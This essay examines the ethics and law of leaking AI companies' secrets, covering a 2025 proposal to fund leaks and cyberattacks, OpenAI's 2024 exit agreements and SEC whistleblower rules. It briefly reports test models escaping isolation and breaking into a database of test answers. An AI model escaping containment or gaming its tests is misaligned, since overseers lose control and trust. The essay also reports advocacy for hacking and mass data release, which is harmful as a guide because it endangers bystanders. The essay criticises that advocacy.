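# Leaking AI Developers' Confidential Information to the Public for the Sake of Safety: Ethics and Law

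## What counts as a leak, and what AI developers keep secret

A leak occurs when someone with access to confidential information discloses it to outsiders without permission. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, hold most of the information about AI that is worth leaking, and governments hold some too. These companies build highly capable AI models and test them privately before the public can use them. Many researchers inside and outside the companies believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some people conclude that if a confidential document could lower the risk, somebody should publish it, even if an employee leaked it or a hacker stole it.

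That conclusion covers acts that differ greatly, both legally and morally. An engineer who writes to her company's board about a failed test has little in common with a stranger who posts a stolen archive, except that both pass on things the company would rather keep quiet.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Leaking and whistleblowing are different, though news reports often use the words interchangeably. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, possibly within the same organization. Leaking is disclosing information to an outsider without permission, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing. An employee who sends a reporter next month's product plans has leaked but is not a whistleblower. This section distinguishes five acts.

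1. Reporting inside the company. A worker takes a concern to a manager, a hotline or the board, and nothing leaves the building. Such channels can be poor. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, imagines one in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*: a phone line to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can bury whatever might embarrass the company.
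2. Reporting to a regulator. The information reaches an outsider, but one with public authority, and whistleblower statutes often protect the worker whether or not the employer agrees.
3. Speaking publicly without documents. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of powerful AI, left in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", a remark that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) carried. An opinion like that need not contain a confidential fact. Once the speaker adds one, it is a leak, paper or no paper.
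4. Leaking documents. An employee gives a reporter memos, messages, test results or code. Readers can check a document in a way that they cannot check a recollection, though documents also tend to carry names and business that have nothing to do with the danger.
5. Publishing hacked or accidentally exposed files. Hacked material comes from someone who broke into a computer system; an accidental exposure happens when the owner leaves files open to the public by mistake. In neither case has an insider weighed the matter and decided that outsiders ought to know.

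Public disclosure means going to the press or to the public at large in any of these forms. Insiders seem to turn to it late. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel, without success, before they approached the media or legislators. This is only one reporter's experience, but it fits the incentives, since going to the press is the route most likely to end a career.

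The source, who takes or passes on the information, is usually a different person from the publisher, who makes it public. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, was the source of the documents on American surveillance that the Guardian published. The law treats the two roles differently, in large part because the source, unlike the publisher, has normally promised to keep the secret. An employee who posts her employer's files on her own account plays both roles. When a company leaves files open on its own website, someone may find them without a source's help.

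Information can be confidential under a contract, trade secret law or government classification, and often under more than one of these. In a confidentiality contract, employees promise their employer not to share what they learn at work. Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and it can bind people who never signed anything. Governments classify information to restrict access to it for the sake of national security, and leaking it can be a crime.

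Contracts restrict the widest range of information. Saunders points out that "confidential information" can mean every nonpublic fact about a company. Under that definition, an employee who hears colleagues say openly that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions could not repeat this outside the company, even though competitors would learn nothing from it. In June 2024, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

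### What insiders know

The most obvious secret an AI developer keeps is the existence and strength of its unreleased models. In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions told the news site Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that are far stronger than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026). Government officials sometimes learn about such models before the public does. In March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that an unreleased model of its own made large cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

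Insiders also know about incidents before the public does. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database that held the answers to the test and belonged to another company, Hugging Face. The public had never had access to the models in that form, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026). Later that year an internal research model got past OpenAI's network isolation, and the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models from September 20 to October 1. It told the public on November 18, almost seven weeks after work had resumed, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

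Test results and security are even less transparent. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an index that scored major developers on how much they tell the public. The average score in 2024 was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what developers do to reduce them. They also found it unclear whether leading companies use basic defences such as access controls on their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want most. Published test scores also wouldn't reveal disagreement among staff. Some of the employees in the Axios account think that the safety problems are fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

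Nearly all the incidents above are public because a company chose to disclose them, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are. Regulators are not much better placed to find out. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs facts about the system's computing power, abilities and uses to show that a law applies to a system that a company uses only internally, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

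In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimated the overall gap between what insiders and outsiders know in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. He compared a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball showing what he would know some months later as an outsider. He judged the two about equally useful for making AI go well when the crystal ball saw two and a half months ahead. He considered inside knowledge of safety work the most valuable: how companies train their models to behave, what goes wrong, and how managers react to evidence of trouble. He ranked early knowledge of what new models can do second, and technical advances in how to build them last. The delays used to be longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before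 releasing it, and kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for about ten months.

The figure of two and a half months does not show that there is little left to leak. It is a guess, though the company staff whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar one at the median. It also applies to someone who talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears the rumours; a legislator or an ordinary newspaper reader is surely further behind. Insiders do not all know everything their company knows, either. Shlegeris thinks that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the distance between a researcher like him and the chief executive. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, predicts that companies will reserve key facts for senior researchers and tighten access as the stakes rise, which would leave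 many would-be sources with nothing decisive to disclose. Shlegeris expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to grow if one company's AI speeds up that company's research so much that it no longer needs to release models to stay ahead.

A partial check came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), noted that this surprised many informed people: METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so its low end matches the top of Greenblatt's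 range. Still, well-connected outsiders appear to have misjudged one of the most important facts about the industry. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because people at the companies had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up. On that reading, the outsiders had heard the claim but lacked the kind of evidence that documents supply, which would have convinced them.

### Technical and strategic information

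Secrets differ in what other people can do with them. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna distinguishes technical information (research papers, data and source code) from strategic information (a developer's goals, forecasts and timelines, and who sits on its ethics board). What a company knows about its product's risks, and what it does about them, is mostly strategic information.

The argument for treating the two differently comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's margin shrinks. A leader with a thin margin cannot pause, or adopt a safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker, without risking its lead. If making a system controllable takes six months after everything else is finished, a team that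 does this work in a close race may lose the lead to a team that skips it. Openness about code and science therefore risks making the last stage of development more dangerous, even if it does good in the short run.

Openness about safety techniques and risks seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it does not lead to too much openness about other things. He thought openness about goals and governance was generally welcome, since it favours projects whose aims many people share and gives rivals some reason to trust one another. He was divided about openness on capabilities, because knowing what AI can do helps governments and the public prepare but may also spur competitors on.

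Bostrom was writing about developers who are open by choice or under pressure from rules or custom, and his argument applies only partly to leaks. Rivals learn as much from leaked code as from code released voluntarily, so the harm is the same. But leaks lack some of the benefits of openness, because a company whose strategy papers are leaked has not shown that it can be trusted. Bostrom also allowed that releasing code early may do little harm, because the code would have spread anyway before AI reached the dangerous stage. This assumes that the dangerous stage is far off, which fewer people in the field would accept now than in 2017.

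The two kinds of information are also hard to separate. Krakovna's own example, the part of a program that defines what an AI system aims at, is code, but publishing it without the rest would show the public what the system is for and not how to build it. METR's study of Anthropic presents the opposite difficulty. The public version gives the pace of progress, but Anthropic had the causes blacked out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the causes were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is almost exactly Bostrom's argument. But Mowshowitz quotes METR as stating that the redactions removed some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Readers got the strategic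 claim without the technical evidence for it, and they cannot tell how much of the redaction served safety and how much served the business.

Suppose an employee has two files. One is a memo in which a manager admits that the company released a model without running a safety test that its published policy requires. The other contains the model's code and weights.

Outsiders learn from the memo that the company broke its word, and perhaps who decided to and why, but competitors learn almost nothing about building a better model. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety protocol may not violate any existing law. If it doesn't, a regulator who received the memo might have no power to act on it. The memo could still do harm if it names junior staff, describes a weakness that an attacker could use, or misleads readers because the team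 ran an equivalent test a week later. Removing names and details and asking the company for its side would prevent most of this harm.

The code does not show whether anyone skipped the test. Leaking the weights would let outsiders run the missing test themselves, which is the best defence of the leak, but a company can give evaluators access for that purpose without making the model public. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy, and nobody can reverse the leak.

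Saunders draws a similar division based on who receives the information. He proposes that concerns go first, anonymously and at the same time, to the board, a regulator and an independent body with the expertise to judge them. If that process fails, the employee may go to the public, disclosing only as much confidential material as is needed to make the point. In his example, the company has thirty days to answer before the employee talks to a reporter. Under this process, a memo about a skipped test could eventually be made public, but it is hard to think of a concern that would require releasing the full code.

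The same four questions apply to these two files and to any real case. What did the person disclose? What else could they have done, and had they tried it? Who was harmed, including people who merely appear in the documents? What did the disclosure lead to? The last question is often the hardest to answer, because a company that changes course after a leak has little reason to admit that the leak caused the change.

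## The 2025 proposal to publish leaked and hacked files from AI companies

Some people would publish both the memo about the skipped test and the model's code. The most explicit case for this comes from Samuel Shadrach (2025), a software developer in India who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). He made it in posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and in a funding request on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects they think will do good. He asked for $20,000 to $200,000 to write a guide for insiders willing to leak classified information and to teach journalists and YouTubers how to handle what they received.

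Shadrach does not speak for any organisation, and his plan has few visible supporters. It is still worth examining because he spells out steps that others leave implicit and lists the objections himself.

### From a leak to a ban

Leaving aside the guide, the argument in the funding request has five links:

1. An insider at an AI company or in government leaks evidence of the danger.
2. Someone publishes the original documents.
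3. Citizens in several countries, and more officials in the US and China, become convinced that AI risk is a top priority.
4. The facts become common knowledge, which makes it in the interest of members of Congress to act.
5. Governments ban AI research worldwide.

Link 1 depends on someone accepting a large personal risk. Shadrach gave the plan a better than 50% chance of succeeding for the source, though by his count everyone except Edward Snowden who had leaked American classified information in the previous thirty years went to prison. He also expected governments to classify much of AI companies' information soon after 2026 or 2027. That would make many leaks a crime rather than a breach of contract.

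Others have considered paying for link 1. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pay to get AI safety info from behind NDA wall*, asked whether donors should compensate an employee who breaks a non-disclosure agreement for legal fees, penalties and a lost career. One commenter warned that insiders might hold back until the money was certain, and that donors would overpay for gossip. The poster suggested letting a few trusted experts hear an outline of the information first and judge whether it was worth buying. In Shadrach's plan, no one other than the source judges whether the leak matters.

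Link 2 reflects Shadrach's distrust of the press. He expects a news organisation to write the story that suits its interests and keep the original files to itself, so he wants YouTubers and foreign outlets to compete with it until somebody posts the originals. He gives at least a 10% chance to a war between the US and China or Russia, in which the American government might forbid its journalists to publish. But Snowden, one of his precedents, took the opposite approach and, as Shadrach notes, picked journalists he trusted and let them choose what to disclose.

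"Common knowledge" in link 4 is a technical term meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A senator who privately worries about AI may keep quiet if she thinks voters haven't noticed and her colleagues wouldn't support her. Once the documents are front-page news, she can't plead ignorance, and she knows her colleagues can't either.

### What one insider could prove

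The chain depends on Shadrach's view that most people reason badly about hypothetical futures but fairly well about clear evidence. He asks readers to imagine two worlds. In one, many people speculate that the US National Security Agency has secret access to cables and operating systems, but nobody finds any proof. In the other, nobody speculates, but someone like Snowden reveals the proof. He expects the proof to convince more people than the speculation. Similarly, he argues, one insider with clear evidence about AI might persuade more people than hundreds who make speculative arguments.

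Shadrach is probably right that documents persuade better than arguments do, but the analogy to Snowden is imperfect because Snowden's files described surveillance that was already going on, while the catastrophe that worries Shadrach has not happened. A leaked test result can prove that a company's model is able to help design a pathogen, and a leaked email can prove that the chief executive knew, but neither can prove that a disaster will follow. Readers still have to reason about a hypothetical future, which Shadrach thinks most people do badly.

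Documents best support claims about the present, and most of what Shadrach lists for an insider to leak is evidence of this kind. The list includes what the newest models can do in hacking, persuasion and weapons research, private notes in which leaders reveal their values, and full accounts of who made a decision and who was shut out of it. These leaks could well convince people that a company is reckless or dishonest, but it would take a further argument to show that nobody anywhere should build the technology.

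### The objections he rejects

Shadrach's funding request came with a long list of reasons not to fund him, and he marked whether he agreed with each. Four of the reasons concern ethics or whether the plan would work.

He responds to the objection that breaking the law is wrong by saying only that he disagrees, that moral disagreements are hard to resolve, and that critics should put their specific point to him. Most people would grant that breaking a law is sometimes right, but he does not address the harder question of what entitles one employee to decide that this is such a time.

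He answers the objection that supporting whistleblowers is right but supporting hackers is wrong by saying that both expose information about people without their consent. He adds that refusing the hackers' help would greatly reduce how much anyone could publish. He is right about consent, but he leaves out the break-in itself and the fact that a hacker, unlike an employee, may have no idea what the files mean.

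He expects sources and journalists to remove most details of private lives that have no political importance. If they don't, he accepts the result, because he thinks a world in which powerful organisations can keep secrets is worse than one in which their members lose some privacy. However, a company's files also contain information about customers, job applicants and relatives, who hold no power that needs to be held to account.

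The remaining objection is that even clear proof will not produce a ban. Shadrach disagrees, but the precedents he cites give his view little support. He concedes that Snowden's disclosures have not led to major changes in surveillance, and that the video WikiLeaks published of a deadly American helicopter attack in Iraq did not significantly change US foreign policy. He claims that the Democratic Party emails of 2016 had a "non-zero influence" on an election. By his own account, these cases reached link 3 but mostly went no further.

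His LessWrong posts go further than the funding request. In *Support the movement against extinction risk due to AI*, a list of things readers could do, he recommended bounties for whistleblowers and, for richer donors, funding cyberattacks on AI companies and the governments that support them. The hackers would publish at least the information relevant to AI risk and, "at maximum", all the data that large technology companies have collected on everyone. He supports publishing all of it but admits that this stance is radical. He also suggested that the operation could sell the companies' code and weights to rival developers if it needed to pay for itself.

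That sale seems inconsistent with campaigning for a ban. Bostrom's argument about thin margins implies that it would make a pause harder. Shadrach guesses instead that a pause would be easier to agree on in a world with no single leader. That may be right, but the buyers would have to choose to negotiate just after paying for the means to race.

By 16 November 2025, he had moved cyberattacks into a three-line summary at the top of *Support the Movement against AI extinction risk* (2025). He wrote that he was not optimistic about persuasion without force. Hackers were now to look for information about people's values and decisions that "makes them look bad in the eyes of the public". A memo about a skipped safety test is worth publishing because it tells people about a danger. But someone searching for whatever will embarrass an executive has no reason to stop at evidence of danger, and would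 probably find private matters more useful.

American courts protect people who argue in general terms that others should break a law, but someone who pays for a particular break-in can face prosecution alongside the person who carries it out.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each link had an 80% chance, the total would be about 33%. One very weak link can lower the total as much as five links at 50%, since four links at 90% and one at 5% also give about 3%.

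Calculations like this tend to be too pessimistic. People who estimate the probabilities often forget that success at one step is evidence about the next. If a leak has already convinced the public in the US and China, the documents must have been damning, and politicians would be more likely to act than they seem today. The calculation also counts any outcome short of a ban as failure, though a leak that led only to outside inspections of AI companies might be well worth it.

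Some of the links may not need a leak. An NBC News poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* found in 2026 that American voters had a worse view of AI, on balance, than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* reports that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres until safety conditions are met. Both developments make links 3 and 4 look more plausible than they did in 2025, but they also weaken the case for leaking, because a leak adds less when the public is already alarmed and some politicians have already acted. Voters' dislike of AI has a lot to do with jobs and surveillance, though, so they might still learn something new from documents about loss of control.

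Link 5 looks by far the weakest. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters wrote in 2025, a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo warning that a company's most powerful AI is working against its makers. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by putting government officials on a joint committee with the company's management. Calls to stop are met with the argument that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A scenario is not evidence of what governments will do, but *AI 2027* takes the danger as seriously as Shadrach does, and in it a leak almost exactly like his leads to oversight but no ban.

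### Is a 3% chance enough?

Someone can accept the 3% and still support the plan. One commenter on the funding request did roughly that, writing that a small chance of a big impact for little money was worth trying.

The reply is strong, as a few more invented numbers can illustrate. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a ban would halve that chance, then a leak with a 3% chance of bringing about the ban lowers the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 12 million lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later.

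Counting people born later makes the figures far larger. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) examines a passage in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance of a future containing 10⁵² happy lives. On that assumption, cutting the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people. Tarsney says this reasoning leads to "Pascalian fanaticism", in which minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs determine every decision. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates the worry with a man in a pub who uses research on existential risk to try to get a free pint out of someone who always maximises expected value.

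However, the charge of fanaticism does not quite fit Shadrach. A chance of 0.15% is small, but people insure their houses against risks of about that size. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, defend their view similarly. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, they suggest that the probabilities involved may not be small enough for fanaticism to be an issue.

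Shadrach's calculation rules out too little. Twelve million expected lives outweigh a burglary, a bribe, the ruin of several thousand bystanders, and even forging the memo. An undetected forgery would move citizens and legislators just as well as a real document, yet the whole appeal of his plan is that it would show people the truth. He told one critic that he was highly open to solutions involving some violence or collateral damage, as long as they were less bad than what superintelligent AI would do. In his November list, he puts assassinating the heads of AI companies under "Probably not useful" and writes that the pros and cons are both significant. He adds that he is not planning this or recommending it to anyone around him. But he still judges it by its usefulness, and this kind of calculation gives him no other ground for rejecting it.

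Greaves and MacAskill's argument from high stakes is much narrower. They hold that we should choose one of the actions with by far the best effects if the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the action violates no serious moral constraint. Risking years in prison is too large a sacrifice for the argument to require, though a leaker may still choose to make it. Hacking a company and posting strangers' data violates a serious moral constraint, so the argument does not support it.

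That does not settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about how firm the constraints are. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen gives a broader version of the same argument, in which high stakes tend to make moral constraints insignificant by comparison. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that even moderate deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, lets a large enough stake override the most serious constraints. A defender of leaking could therefore argue that extinction is such a stake. This defence works best when the constraint is minor, since breaking a confidentiality agreement to reveal a skipped safety test needs far less justification than breaking into a company.

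Two features of the calculation also count against the more extreme proposals, even for someone who recognises no constraints.

High stakes increase the possible harm of a leak as much as the possible benefit. If the sale of model weights or the reaction of a frightened military raised the chance of extinction by 0.15 percentage points, that would cancel the expected gain of 12 million lives, and any larger increase would make the leak a catastrophe by Shadrach's own standard. Nobody can measure either the benefit or the harm to within a fraction of a percentage point. A source therefore cannot decide whether to publish from the size of the stakes, which only makes a wrong guess about whether the leak would raise or lower the risk more harmful. An executive who believes her company is the careful one could use the same calculation to justify lying to regulators to stay ahead.

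An expected-value calculation must also count the harm to bystanders at nearly full weight, because that harm is nearly certain. Suppose a source could post either a memo about a skipped test or the company's entire archive. Posting the archive would hardly make a ban more likely than posting the memo would, but it would cause almost all of the harm to people who had done nothing wrong. Compared with a limited release, releasing everyone's personal data therefore does much more harm for little added benefit, whatever one thinks of the risk from AI.

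### Backlash

The most direct criticism on LessWrong was that the targets would retaliate. One commenter wrote that sponsoring cyberattacks would produce blowback "that more than defeats the purpose". The plan attacks enormous groups of people, and groups under attack usually hit back, which tends to undo whatever the attack gained. The commenter added that starting a war over AI would probably just push it into military use much faster. The same commenter expected that releasing everyone's data would end in mass death, probably through a war that somebody started in response to the sudden loss of privacy.

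Shadrach agreed that he would be attacking many groups, and asked why that should undo the benefit. On military use, he replied that he already expected AI to become the American defence establishment's main concern by 2026 or 2027, so his actions would not speed this up much. He also agreed that governments might fall and a war might start, but said he was fairly confident that the result would be good on balance, and promised to publish his reasons later.

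His answer about the military is weaker than it looks. Even if armed forces are bound to take an interest in AI, a foreign-funded attack on an American developer would give officials a strong reason to classify its work and restrict who sees it. That would weaken link 1, since fewer employees would know anything worth leaking and those who did would face criminal charges for leaking it. It would also weaken link 5, because a government that thinks it is under attack is unlikely to give up the technology by treaty. He also concedes that the plan might start a war but puts off the case for its benefits, which is the most important part of judging whether the risk is justified.

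The objection is much weaker against an insider who leaks a memo. Her employer may sue her and tighten its security, but a military response is unlikely.

Another commenter doubted that stirring up the public was wise, and compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice bringing a broomstick to life and being unable to stop it. Shadrach granted that people would do many counterproductive things with information about AI risk, and said that the only remedy was to persuade them, like everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, also wants to reach large audiences and halt the race to superintelligence, but its *Take Action* advises supporters that a large coalition is likely to be more useful than a small, passionate one, and that partisan polarisation would be very bad. A campaign that relies on stolen files would struggle to hold such a coalition together.

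The plan does not seem to have got far. The funding request drew two friendly comments, one of which made its support conditional on Shadrach sorting out the legal side, which he had called his biggest gap. In November 2025 Shadrach reported that he had worked on the guide using his own savings and had messaged more than 1,000 employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. He did not say whether any had answered. He complained that when he tried to discuss an AI pause and American politics on LessWrong, readers downvoted his posts without replying. He also said he was more interested in how to improve the guide than in whether people thought it was a good idea.

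## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

An employee who did what Shadrach asked would have broken a promise to their employer. In May 2024, about eighteen months before he reported on his messages to AI company staff, a much smaller leak showed how hard OpenAI pressed people for such promises. Former employees gave the news site Vox the papers that the company had asked them to sign on leaving. These were contracts, letters and emails, and included no code, model weights or test results.

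### Seven days to sign

When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he at first said only "I resigned." In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Vox, 17 May 2024), Kelsey Piper gave one reason why former staff so rarely talked. She had seen an exit agreement that forbade them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity often made up most of an employee's pay and could be worth millions of dollars.

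Five days later Vox published key documents from the hundreds of pages its sources had supplied. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their equity. Two employees received papers that expired after only seven days. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets staff turn their shares into cash. Shares he could not sell would be worth little to him, though OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken them away.

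Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, left without signing the exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. In a LessWrong thread where the user simeon_c proposed that donors reward him, Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He added that he was not completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement on joining. He thought at the time that he had given up the equity, but he ultimately kept it.

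OpenAI changed its position in stages. After Piper's first article, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a new policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that he had not known about the provision and that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, which contained similar powers. CNBC reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. The release excluded agreements in which both sides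 had promised not to criticise each other, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees.

The company was less clear about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. When senators later asked it to commit to not excluding critics from these offers, it repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity.

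Good evidence suggests that the leak changed OpenAI's course. The company was holding people to the seven-day deadline that spring, and it released past employees only after the press had the documents. Altman may well be right, though, that a fix was under way.

### What a company can enforce

A confidentiality clause covers information, whereas a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and based entirely on public facts. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build human-level AI, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. This opinion revealed no company secret, so the confidentiality agreement he signed on joining probably allowed it, but the exit agreement would have forbidden it. If OpenAI had sued him for breaking the exit agreement, he could not have defended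 himself by proving the remark true, as he could in a libel case, because the claim would not have depended on the remark being false.

Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. The company can sue for damages, but it has to prove what the breach cost it, which is hard to do for one critical interview. Some contracts fix the damages in advance, but courts will not award a sum so far out of proportion to any likely loss that it amounts to a punishment. The company can also ask a judge to order the person to stop talking. If the information is a trade secret, the company has a separate claim with heavier penalties.

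OpenAI's threat to withhold equity was more effective than any of these remedies, because the company did not have to go to court. The former employee would have had to sue a company worth some $80 billion to get the shares back.

Vox had no contract with OpenAI to break. But a company can try to sue a publisher for persuading someone else to break a contract, and fear of such a suit has sometimes led publishers to hold back a story. In 1995 the American broadcaster CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, because its lawyers worried that his old employer would bring such a claim. CBS broadcast the interview the following year, after the Wall Street Journal had published his testimony. American courts have rarely made news organisations pay damages for true reports on matters of public concern.

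Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of silence, for example because the parties never made a valid contract. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that OpenAI's exit agreement was invalid for this reason. Contract law generally does not allow one side to surprise the other with new terms, or to add terms without giving something in return. OpenAI's employment contract had mentioned only a "general release", which normally means giving up legal claims against the employer, and the company offered equity that the employee already owned in return for a lifetime of silence. The commenter was reasoning from first principles, and had not seen the contracts or researched Californian law. The argument is plausible, but an employee with seven days to decide and millions of dollars at stake could hardly have relied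 on it.

The other ground is public policy. Most American courts refuse to enforce a term when the public interest against it clearly outweighs the interest in holding people to their contracts. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), a surveying firm had promised to keep its findings about an oil well confidential. It discovered that the well slanted under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The well's owners sued for breach and lost, because a federal appeals court would not enforce a promise to conceal what might be a crime.

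How much someone takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected her company of defrauding the government copied about eleven gigabytes of its files. Another federal appeals court enforced her confidentiality agreement because she had copied so indiscriminately. It left open whether public policy might excuse someone who took only the documents she reasonably needed.

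These cases offer limited reassurance to a worried employee of an AI company. Judges are most willing to excuse a breach of contract that exposes a crime or fraud, but much of what frightens AI researchers is legal. An employee who leaked the memo about a skipped safety test would have to persuade a judge that the public interest clearly outweighed the contract, even though the company had broken no law. The judge would rule only after the employee had taken the risk of leaking it.

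### The complaint to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, relies on insiders to report fraud and can pay them a share of the penalties. Its Rule 21F-17, set out in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report.

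In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported their seven-page letter to the SEC, which referred to a formal complaint they had already filed. They alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received the letter from whistleblowers and gave reporters a copy, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions. He also asked how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and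 whether the company had granted it.

OpenAI's main public defence, that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, would not help it much under this rule. The SEC penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker over exit agreements that about 148 people had signed (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026). The agreements expressly allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the clause or the clause had kept anyone quiet. Being a private company is no defence either. PLI's *Another Violation of Whistleblower Protection Rules* describes a $225,000 penalty in 2023 against Monolith Resources, which was privately held, as OpenAI was.

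But the penalties are small, and the rule is narrow. Foot Locker paid $148,000, roughly $1,000 for each person who signed. The rule protects reports to SEC staff about possible violations of securities law. It would cover an employee who told the SEC that her company had lied to investors about its safety testing, but not one who said the testing was dangerously poor, unless investors had been misled. It does not protect anyone who takes documents to Vox.

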